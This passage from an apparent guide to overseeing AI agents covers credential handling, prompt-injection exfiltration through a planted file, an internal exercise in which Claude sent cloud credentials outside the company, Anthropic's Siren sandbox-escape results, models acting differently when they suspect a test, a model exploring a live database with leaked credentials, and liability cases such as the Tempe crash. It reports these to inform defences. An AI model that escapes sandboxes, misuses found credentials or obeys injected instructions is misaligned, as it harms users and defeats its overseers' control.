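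The test set has to be large enough to measure how often both checks miss the same dangerous action. If it contains 100 dangerous actions and the first check misses 10 per cent, only ten cases can be used to measure how often the second check misses what the first one missed. If the second check misses eight of those ten, its true miss rate on such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent. With 1,000 dangerous actions, the first check would miss 100, and if the second missed 80 of those, the range would narrow to between about 71 and 87 per cent.

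Ordinary work contains too few of these cases, so organisations plant failures to supply them. They can test alerts in the same way, by sending a harmless one at an inconvenient hour and recording who responds and how soon. They can also test a backup by restoring it, after confirming that the agent's account cannot delete it. They should add real accidents and near misses to the set of planted cases.

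The remaining task is to record what no control covers and who is responsible for it. Part of the record for the booking site might look like this.

| Agent's action | Existing control | What it leaves uncovered | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit project files | Sandbox | Lost work inside the project folder | The developer, who keeps hourly copies elsewhere |
| Delete shared branches | Automated reviewer | Deletions that the reviewer wrongly believes the user wanted | The repository's owner, who keeps a separate backup |
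| Publish the site | Automatic tests | Changes to customer data that no test examines | Nobody yet |
| Change bookings for another company's agent | Review of each request | Whether the customer agreed | Nobody yet |

The last two rows show where to start. The developer could take responsibility for reading a list of database changes before publishing, and the site's manager could require a customer's confirmation before any agent changes a booking. The record goes out of date whenever someone gives the agent a new tool, connects it to another service or writes a broader allow rule, so whoever makes that change should have to update the record.

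## How should an agent's credentials and secrets be handled?

An agent usually needs a credential to connect to another service, and the credential's permissions limit the harm the agent can do there. In the booking site session, the agent logged in with a token that a colleague had created to administer the customer database. From then on, a mistake by the agent could affect customers' records, even though the developer had only asked for a new version of the site.

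Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and automated reviewers make failures less likely, but the possible damage grows as people give agents more access. Restricting access limits that damage; for example, an agent with read-only access to a database can't delete it.

### What a valid token proves

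When a request arrives with a token, the server checks that the token is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the requested operation. Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, like a house key. The server usually can't check whether the token's owner wanted this particular action.

An outside report showed that an attacker could steal a user's files through Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. The agent's code runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only one folder and a list of approved internet addresses. The list includes Anthropic's own servers because the product needs them. In the reported attack, a malicious file in the folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Every check passed because the address was approved and the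 key was valid. Requests from Cowork look the same to Anthropic's servers as requests from any other program, so the company put a filter inside the virtual machine that lets through only requests carrying the token issued for that session.

In a closely related failure, which security researchers call the confused deputy problem, a program uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a directory that also held the computer's billing records. Users could choose where the compiler saved its debugging output. One user entered the name of the billing file, which that user had no right to change, and the compiler overwrote it.

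In the Cowork case, the agent is the deputy. It has the user's permission to read the files, and the attacker directs how it uses that permission through text. Hardy's compiler could have avoided the mistake by opening the output file with the user's permissions instead of its own. That remedy requires a program to identify whose authority applies to each request. But a language model receives the user's instructions, web pages and files as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart, so software outside the model has to keep them separate.

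The agent's use of the colleague's token was a different kind of failure, because nobody had tricked the agent. It was trying to do what the developer had asked. But the server, like Anthropic's, had no basis for rejecting the request.

### Where a secret can leak

A secret is a credential or other value that must stay confidential to keep a system safe. Suppose the booking site charges customers through a payment company, which has given the developer a secret key. The developer saves the key in a settings file inside the project folder. An agent with access to that folder can read the key, and so can any program the agent runs there.

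When the site starts, it copies the key into an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program. This keeps the key out of the site's code, but programs started from the same session usually inherit the variable. If a payment test fails, the agent may print all the settings, including the key, to find the cause. The output enters the model's context, the text the model can read at that moment, as a tool result. Unless the model runs on the developer's own machine, this sends the key to the company that runs the model.

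Copies of the key then multiply. The trace may record the tool result containing the key, and the team may forward its logs to an outside monitoring service. The agent might write the key into a short script to repeat the failed payment, then save the script in the shared repository. The key stays in the repository's history even if someone later deletes that line. If the agent sends the script to an outside tool for debugging, it sends the key too. An agent that keeps notes between sessions could also save the key there and load it again in a later session.

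Some of these leaks have happened without an attacker. Anthropic's internal incident log describes one agent that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to a computing cluster inside the company, and another that tried to share a script through an external service, although the user might have considered its contents confidential.

Attackers can also target the file that holds a secret. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine instructions, but one step was to collect the employee's cloud credentials and send them outside the company. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing suspicious for the model to detect, and Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. Anthropic concluded that only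 limits on which files the agent could open and where it could send data would have stopped the attack.

Staff then created a new exposure during the investigation by sharing the working prompt in the company's chat system. Someone pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read those messages.

### When an agent looks for another key

An agent that gets a login error has a reason to search for other credentials, as the booking site's agent did, even if nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's automated reviewer has rules against this because a working token may be meant for a different task.

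Anthropic has since measured how often its models do such things. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test that gives models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Something just outside the sandbox would help the model finish, but the task never permits the model to leave. The bait is a credential, a file or a service resembling the internet, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026). The test combined 26 sandboxes with different tasks and pressures to produce more than 1,700 scenarios, and the models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

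The four newest models reached outside in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. Anthropic separately counted "misaligned use", where the model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The company has also published results from another escape test, which counted how often models used outside material in more than 1,800 scenarios. The two tests measure different things, so the columns below aren't comparable.

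| Model | Misaligned use in Siren | Use of outside material in the other test |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | Not reported |
| Mythos 5.2 | 0.6–1.6% (range for the four newest models) | 3.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | Same range | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Same range | 5.1% |

The improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 is far too large to be chance. The gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could be chance, since 3.1 and 3.3 per cent of 1,800 scenarios are about 56 and 59 cases. Neither column is a rate for credentials alone. The rates also don't predict how often this happens in ordinary work, because every scenario contained a temptation and an easy way out.

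The models may also have behaved differently because they suspected a test. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses a separate set of audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that influence a real choice. cheema criticises Anthropic for saying little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Suspicion of a test could therefore explain some of the low misuse rate.

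Instructions that gave the model wide control of its machine, or asked for a thorough search with an account of everything checked, mattered more than urgency. Removing such text lowered the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most six points. A developer who writes "do whatever you need to get this deployed" may encourage the agent to search for a second token.

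Plain rules, by contrast, reduced reaching outside the sandbox by 68 to 96 per cent. They named the type of sandbox and listed six limits, including an instruction to stop and say so when something was missing. Giving the model a tool for reporting weaknesses lowered it by 7 to 33 points. With both measures and Anthropic's automated reviewer in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and was 0.1 per cent in Mythos 5, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). The report adds that Anthropic doesn't regard these measures as a replacement for configuring the sandbox properly.

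#### A security company's database

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real companies' systems during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet.

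Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes an incident in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public site. A security company's scanner installed the package, which exposed the company's access credentials to the model. Mythos 5 then used them to explore the company's live database. It didn't know the company existed until it received the credentials, but Anthropic still called its behaviour reckless because the model had considerable evidence that the internet connection was real.

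The model had been instructed to attack a simulated target, so the incident is weak evidence of how often ordinary agents, such as one deploying a website, misuse credentials. It is more useful as an example of misplaced access, because a scanner that opens packages from strangers could reach credentials for a live database. Without those credentials, the scanner could still have installed the package, but the model could not have used it to get into the database.

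The incidents also took a long time to discover. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth happened in January but came to light only in August, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

### Protections, step by step

The first step is to give the agent its own identity. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) says organisations must treat agents as distinct identities, with their own lifecycle and accountability. If the booking site's agent logs in as the developer, the server's records can't show which of them deleted a file, and no one can shut the agent out without also shutting out the developer. A separate account solves both problems, provided the record also names the person the agent was working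 for.

That identity should have least privilege, meaning only the access the task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. For a deployment, this might be permission to upload files to one web server. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin computer science lecture, lists a credential that reached both the development and live systems as one cause of the Replit deletion. Least privilege is harder to apply when a service offers only two kinds of key, one that can read everything and one that can do everything.

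Tokens should also expire quickly. If a thief copies a token at a random moment in its life, a ten-minute token has five minutes left on average, and a one-year key has six months. Short lifetimes work well against the theft of secrets that sit in logs until someone finds them. They do much less against an agent that is already misusing a token, because it can do the damage before the token expires, as when an agent destroyed PocketOS's database and backups in nine seconds.

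OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing a password. When a developer connects an agent to a service, the agent's software opens the service's own login page, where the developer logs in and sees the permissions requested. If the developer agrees, the service sends back a one-time code, which the software exchanges for an access token with those permissions. The software may also get a refresh token, which it can use to get new access tokens without asking the developer again. An agent that can read the refresh token effectively has long-term access, even if its access tokens expire quickly.

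The OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, published *Identity Management for Agentic AI* in 2025. The white paper recommends using proven standards such as OAuth 2.0 rather than inventing new ones, according to The Paypers' *OpenID Foundation warns of security flaws in AI agent identity*. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, similarly advises that a language model should act with the particular user's permissions and request only the minimum it needs. It also recommends that the system receiving a request, not the model, decide what to allow.

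#### Keeping the secret away from the model

Even a limited token can leak if the model sees it. A broker prevents this by holding the token and making requests for the agent. Because the token never enters the model's context, a prompt injection can't make the model reveal it. For example, when the agent asks to upload version 41 of the site, the broker checks that this agent may upload to this server, attaches the token, sends the request, and returns the result with any trace of the token removed.

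Anthropic's Cowork uses a related design. The user's credentials stay in the password store on their computer, and the virtual machine receives only a limited token for the session. The user or company can revoke that token without affecting the user's other access.

A broker can still be a confused deputy. If it forwards every request to the web server, an agent under an attacker's influence can send a request to delete the site, and the broker will attach the token as usual. A broker protects best when it accepts only a few specific operations, such as "upload a version". It can also have faults of its own. Anthropic found that its well-tested isolation software held up, while the proxy it had written itself failed.

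#### Fresh confirmation, records and revocation

For a sensitive step, the service can require the person to prove their identity again, for example with a fingerprint on their phone. This is stronger than a click on a permission prompt, because an agent that controls the screen may be able to click but can't provide a fingerprint. Each confirmation should cover only one action. The UT Austin lecture suggests an approval that works once and expires after 15 minutes, and warns against treating an approver's absence as consent.

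A useful log entry records the agent, the person it was working for, the action, the approver and the token's permissions, but never the token itself. But a log may not reveal that an agent has been hijacked. Anthropic points out that when a malicious instruction has led an agent to leak data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Security teams can detect misuse by planting a fake credential, called a honeytoken, where an agent that strays from its task would find it. No legitimate task needs the honeytoken, so any attempt to use it is suspicious. Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (2026) applies the idea to detecting and stopping agents that go beyond their task.

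Revocation, or cancelling a credential before it expires, limits the damage after an alert. It can fail without anyone noticing, because some servers check only a token's signature and expiry time and keep accepting a cancelled token until it expires. The developer should therefore test revocation on each service before relying on it. Where revocation takes effect slowly, a short expiry time is the better protection.

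### One deployment with two credentials

Suppose the developer asks the agent to deploy version 41 at 10:00. In the first case, the agent has a permanent administrator key for everything the company runs with its hosting provider: the web server, the customer database and the backups. In the second, the developer confirms the deployment on a phone and the agent gets a token that permits uploads to the web server until 10:10. To make the comparison fair, the agent can read the token directly from an environment variable, with no broker.

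At 10:03 the upload fails. The agent prints its settings to find out why, which writes the credential to a log that the company sends to a monitoring service. At 10:05 the agent decides that an old column in the customer database is causing the failure and tries to delete it.

| Event | Permanent administrator key | Ten-minute token for the web server |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tries to delete the database column | The deletion succeeds | The database refuses |
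| Someone finds the credential in the log three weeks later | It opens the server, database and backups | It expired three weeks ago |
| The agent uploads a faulty version of the site | The upload succeeds | The upload succeeds |
| The deployment takes 12 minutes | It continues | It stops at 10:10 with a login error |
| The developer learns of the leak | They must replace the key everywhere it is in use and check months of activity | They check ten minutes of activity on one server |

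The token prevents the deletion and makes the leaked copy worthless. It doesn't stop the faulty upload, because it is meant to allow uploads, so someone still has to check what is in version 41. The live site has its own access to customer records, so an agent that can replace the site's code can indirectly do anything the site can do.

The login error at 10:10 in the 12-minute deployment is the kind of obstacle that led the agent to look for a colleague's token. Short-lived tokens will cause more of these errors, so the agent needs a simple way to request an extension, an instruction to stop and report the error, and no access to other keys. A team that shortens its tokens but leaves an administrator key in a settings file may have made things worse.

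### What people should decide about access

The person responsible for a system should decide whether an agent gets access to it, and that person isn't always the agent's user. For example, a developer may be able to approve a command that uses a colleague's token, but the developer has no right to lend that token. The person granting access should know what the agent will do with it, which data the agent can reach and when the access ends.

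A person should also approve any increase in an agent's access. The agent can explain why it needs more, but it shouldn't be able to grant it to itself. The role it proposes may also not match the request. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only billing access, Claude chose a role with full administrative control of the account. The automated reviewer caught the mismatch. A person could easily have approved the change if the approval prompt had shown only an unfamiliar role name, so the prompt should say in plain words what the role can do.

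The decision to use a credential on a live system should be separate from the decision to grant it, since a credential may be safe to hold but risky to use at a particular moment. Under the approach in the UT Austin lecture, agents can read files automatically with limited credentials, but a person must approve the exact action before a deployment. Deleting data or replacing a root key, which controls a whole account, requires either two people or an emergency procedure with stronger identity checks and a review afterwards.

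After a leak, the secret needs rotating, which means replacing it with a new one and cancelling the old one. If the live site still depends on the old key, cancelling it immediately will stop bookings, but waiting gives a thief more time to use it. Someone who understands both risks has to choose. If the key can delete the customer database, a short outage is usually the better choice. An agent can list the places that use the old key, but letting it create new keys would give it more access during an incident that may have started with the agent.

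Decisions about an agent's credentials come up when someone connects a service, changes a role, releases a version or discovers a leak. They are few enough for a person to consider each one properly, unlike the frequent permission prompts that cause approval fatigue.

### Pasting a secret into a chat

When the token expires at 10:10, the quickest fix is for the developer to paste an administrator key into the conversation and write "use this". This undoes most of the protections. The key enters the model's context, which the broker was meant to prevent. It carries an administrator's permissions instead of the agent's, and it doesn't expire in ten minutes. The service's records will probably attribute everything the agent does with it to the key's owner. The key may also remain in a conversation history that the developer can't fully erase.

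An automated reviewer may also treat a pasted key with the words "use this" as broad permission. The developer meant the key for one upload but didn't specify that in the message.

A developer who pastes a key into a conversation with an agent should treat it as exposed and rotate it. Deleting the message isn't enough, because the key may already be in the trace, a command or a file the agent wrote. If the agent needs a new credential, the developer can enter it in the credential broker or connect the service through OAuth, so that the conversation contains only the name of the connection.

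### What remains unsettled for consumer agents

Official guidance is still developing. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a project and sets no requirements. In it, NIST asks how organisations should identify agents and control their access. The draft received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST has published a summary of them and now takes comments on a rolling basis. In a post based on the responses, NIST says that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades, and urges developers to build on existing standards.

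This work mainly addresses organisations, whose administrators can issue and cancel separate accounts. Someone who connects a personal agent to their email and bank has no administrator to do this. Access to an email account can also give access to other accounts, because other services send password resets there. An agent with permission to read all of a person's mail may be able to see the codes that are supposed to prove the person is present. A service that needs fresh confirmation from the person therefore has to get it through something the agent can't reach, such as a fingerprint reader or a separate device.

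OAuth helps only if the email provider offers suitable permissions. A user might want an agent to read one airline's messages for one week, but the provider may offer only access to the whole mailbox or none. Agents that operate a web browser may not use OAuth at all. On a site where the user is already logged in, they act through the user's ordinary session, with all its powers and no separate token to limit or revoke. According to SecurityInformed's report on the OpenID Foundation's white paper, such agents bypass standard security checks, and one possible response is to restrict parts of the internet.

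A spending limit or a single-use card number could cap the loss from an agent's payments without requiring the person to confirm every purchase. Neither shows whether the person wanted a particular hotel on particular dates. A shop might ask for proof that the agent is acting for a real customer, while the customer wants proof that the agent won't accept a substitute, and there is no settled way to provide both.

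It is also unclear whose identity a personal agent should use. Agents sometimes act alone and sometimes for a user, and the white paper warns that current systems don't track the difference well. Anthropic suggests that the answer may be a mixture of giving the agent its own identity and letting it inherit the user's permissions. A token that names both the person and the agent would let a bank apply a lower limit to the agent than to the person. The bank, the shop and the agent's developer would have to recognise the same kind of token, and the person would need one place to see every connection and cancel any of them.

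## Who is responsible when the person watching fails to act?

A token that identifies both the person and the agent can show on whose behalf the agent acted, but not who should be held responsible for the harm if the person could have stopped the agent and didn't. Courts and investigators have dealt with that question mostly in cases where a driver was supervising a car that steers itself.

### The Tempe crash

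On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise the software and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras.

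| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drove at 44 mph | Looked down at the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classed her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changed its classification several times and predicted that she would stay out of the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round it | Kept looking down |
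| 1.2 | Recognised an imminent collision and held back its braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown | Had her eyes on the road |
| 0.02 | Gave up control | Turned the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

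Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In an emergency, Uber's software delayed hard braking for a second in case the alarm was false. The design relied on the operator to act during that second, but didn't alert her when it began. The software also didn't brake hard to soften the impact if its maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent the crash. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, Volvo's system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

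The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. She looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond. But according to TTNews' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*, the operator's lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was looking at a work messaging program on another phone.

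Uber banned phone use and pointed a camera at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that they had ever reviewed this operator's recordings. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The driver then had to record unusual events, which the second person had done on a laptop, and no longer had a colleague who might have noticed the phone.

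The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, as well as weak state oversight and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs. These findings don't assign legal blame, and US law bars the use of NTSB reports in lawsuits for damages.

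The criminal cases ended very differently for the operator and the company. Sheila Polk (2019), an Arizona county attorney, took the case because the original prosecutor's office had worked with Uber. She found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but gave no reasons in her letter. She sent the case back for further review and called for an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen. Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

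### Can the nearest person take too much of the blame?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people who supervise automation can be blamed for failures they had limited power to prevent. The title compares these supervisors to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. When a supervisor takes the blame, it protects the technology and the people who designed and managed it.

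The argument is that automation spreads control among designers, managers and operators, but the rules may leave responsibility with the operator. US aviation rules, for example, make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft even though software flies it most of the time. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, as it did on Air France 447, only the pilot can have failed under these rules.

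Elish finds the same pattern after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control room had no direct indicator of a critical water level, so operators relied on a misleading substitute and shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Early headlines blamed human error. When a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press instead blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the fault, and the story became public only after months of inquiry. Elish therefore expects misplaced blame mainly immediately after a highly publicised accident.

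The public does not consistently shield companies from blame either. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites a study by Li and colleagues in which people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle crashed than when a human driver did. Elish describes how blame can fall on operators, especially in the United States, and sets aside theories of legal liability.

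The Tempe case fits her pattern in several ways. Days after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the operator were possible. Five years later, only the operator had been convicted. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that blame shifts in the same way in current AI products, where having a "human in the loop" moves liability to users and contractors while providers disclaim responsibility for later harm.

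#### The duties an operator can meet

The counterargument is that an operator with limited control still has some control. The prosecutor told the court that "the defendant had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road. The defence lawyer answered that such a crash was bound to happen eventually with one person in the car.

*What's my role?* (2024), which maps the responsibilities in the Tempe case, finds the operator blameworthy for failing to monitor, but also finds that other people's failures had shifted risk onto her. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) uses her sentence as an example of a wider concern that the operator nearest to an accident is often not the most culpable person. It argues that blaming operators is unfair when they do not meet the conditions for moral responsibility.

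The operator could have put her phone away simply by deciding to, but staying alert on a route that the software had already driven 73 times under her supervision was much harder, as the research on monitoring shows. Because she failed at the easier duty, her case offers little guidance on how to treat someone who watches conscientiously and still misses the danger.

That second kind of failure may be common among people who supervise AI agents. It is fair to blame the booking site's developer for lending an agent a colleague's token or approving a deletion without reading it. Blame is harder to justify if the developer read the request carefully but the prompt left out the fact that made the request dangerous.

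*Don't blame me* (2026) studies how people judge their own responsibility when a support system limits their options and is wrong. In its experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated drone through ten critical situations. The paper recommends that designers give overseers enough knowledge of the situation and the power to change the outcome, because responsibility requires both. A permission prompt that offers only "allow" and "refuse", with no way to inspect the files, may provide the power without the knowledge.

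### A jury that divided the fault

A criminal court decides whether a particular defendant committed a crime, but a civil jury can often divide responsibility among several parties, as one in Miami did in August 2025.

In April 2019 a man was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system switched on. He dropped his phone and bent to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver was entirely at fault, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)* (2025). The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible.

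Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the verdict consisted of $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to set it aside, saying that the evidence more than supported it.

Tesla has appealed the verdict, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc.* (2026) listed the appeal as pending in July 2026. That month, the Chamber and its allies urged the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the verdict reversed. Failing that, they want the punitive award cut to about $128 million, three times the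 compensation.

The verdict shows that a maker can be held liable even when the driver was obviously careless. The comparison with Tempe is limited because the Tesla driver was a customer using a finished product, while the Uber operator was an employee testing a prototype under company rules. Neither case settles who pays when an agent deletes a database, where nobody is injured and a contract may limit what the user can claim from the agent's maker.

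### What the EU AI Act requires

Lawmakers can also set duties before anything goes wrong. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The article lists what the overseer must be able to do, as appropriate to the circumstances. The examples in the table involve a hypothetical agent that ranks job applicants.

| What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
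|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice anomalies | See that the agent ranks people with foreign degrees unusually low |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Read some applications before looking at the ranking |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know whether a score predicts performance or only measures a match with the job description |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Interview someone the agent ranked last |
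| Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt the agent before it sends rejections |

Article 14 places its main duty on the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, and doesn't require the overseer to succeed at any of this. The provider must build the necessary controls into the product or specify measures for its customers to take. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to give the oversight job to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, follow the provider's instructions, and monitor how the system works. On paper, then, the Act avoids making the individual overseer take the blame for the system's failures, though an employer could still discipline the overseer after one.

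The law is unusually specific in mentioning automation bias, but it requires only awareness, which did not help Skitka's students notice the events that their aid failed to flag. Mitchell and colleagues criticize governance frameworks more broadly, because they describe what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether people can realistically do it at each decision point.

#### Do ordinary agents fall under these rules?

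The Act has no separate category for agents. A system counts as high-risk mainly because of its use, for example in hiring, credit scoring, education or policing, or because it is a safety component of a regulated product. Article 14 therefore normally covers an agent that filters job applicants but not one that deploys a booking website, however much damage that agent could do to the site.

The same general-purpose agent can therefore move from one group to the other when someone gives it a new task. If a company turns an agent that was not high-risk into one that selects job candidates, the company may take on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's. Someone who uses an agent for purely personal purposes isn't a deployer under the Act.

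The 2024 text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Guides written in 2024 will give the original dates, so a company should take its deadline from the amended law.

### Green's objection to oversight requirements

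Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) challenges the idea behind rules like Article 14. Green examined 41 policies that called for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. His argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The policies rely on people to catch an algorithm's errors and correct its unfair results.
2. Research shows that people often can't do this. They follow bad advice, and when they override an algorithm, they often override the wrong decisions.
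3. A requirement for human oversight therefore often fails to prevent the harm it is meant to prevent.
4. The requirement still makes the algorithm look safe, so an agency can adopt a flawed system and leave the frontline worker to answer for its mistakes.

Green concludes that the burden of proof should shift to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting one, the agency should have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public should then be able to approve or reject the justification through a democratic process.

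Later evidence about agents supports the second step for one common form of oversight, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But how well people oversee agents depends heavily on the conditions. Yan's participants, who had no other task, blocked most unrequested actions, and better information more than halved unsafe approvals in the study by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues. These results are evidence against any general claim that people can't oversee AI, and they are a reason to test each arrangement before relying on it.

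The fourth step is harder to establish because it requires evidence that officials would have rejected or repaired a flawed system if they had not been able to point to a human overseer. Elish's cases show how blame can move to an operator after an accident, but not why anyone adopted the technology.

Defenders of oversight requirements can accept much of this and still object to the conclusion. An overseer who catches one error in seven prevents some harm, as long as nobody weakens another safeguard because the overseer is there. If an algorithm refuses someone a benefit, that person may also need an official who can hear new facts and reverse the decision, and experiments on error detection don't measure the value of that.

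If an algorithm makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace, a long approval process also does harm, because the officials keep making more mistakes in the meantime. This justifies comparing the proposed system with the existing one, and asking for more proof where the possible harm is greater. It does less to justify accepting oversight without any evidence, because a pilot study with known errors could often provide some.

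Green wrote about governments, which owe the public a justification for how they make decisions. A business choosing a coding agent has no comparable public to consult. His demand for evidence is the part of the proposal that applies best to businesses, and anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard could reasonably be required to supply it.

### Government guidance for agents

Singapore's government published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework addresses agents directly, whatever their use, so it covers ordinary business agents that fall outside Article 14. It asks organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy in advance, choose when a person must approve an action, and divide responsibility among those who build, deploy and use the agent. It also warns of automation bias and advises organisations to check that human oversight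 remains effective. The framework is voluntary, so a company faces no penalty under it for ignoring this advice.

A report by Reid and colleagues, funded by the Australian government, identifies who is in a position to act on each risk it covers. A company could use it to see which duties it can carry out alone and which depend on an agreement with others. The report makes no policy recommendations, so identifying the party best placed to act doesn't make that party legally responsible.

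### Evidence that oversight works

Uber had a rule against phones, trained operators for at least three weeks, and recorded video of them at work. It could have passed an audit that checked only whether these measures existed. The company also identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, but it had kept records only of the checks that found a violation. Without the total number of checks, nobody could tell whether phone use was rare or supervisors seldom checked for it.

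Records of agent oversight can leave similar gaps.

| What a company can record | What it leaves open | Stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A named person approved the action | Whether that person could recognise a dangerous one | The share of planted dangerous actions that reviewers stop, and of harmless ones that they block |
| Reviewers completed a course | Whether they still apply it after months of harmless requests | The same test, repeated without notice during ordinary work |
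| Reviewers have authority to stop the agent | Whether they dare to use it | Cases where someone stopped it and managers accepted the delay, even when the alarm was false |
| No serious accident has occurred | Whether the reviewers prevented any | A comparison with similar low-risk work that nobody reviewed |

The number of tests matters as much as the score. If reviewers stop all 20 planted actions, their true miss rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent. If they stop all 100 in a larger test, the upper limit falls to about 3 per cent. Both figures apply only to dangerous actions like the planted ones.

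Sometimes a company can see that its oversight is inadequate without running a test. Suppose it sends one employee 200 requests an hour, which leaves 18 seconds for each. In the experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, people using the most effective display took a median of 33 seconds per decision. An employee on that schedule can't give every request that much time. If a dangerous action gets through, the person who set the schedule should share responsibility with the person who clicked "allow".

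## Which decisions should go to a person, and how often?

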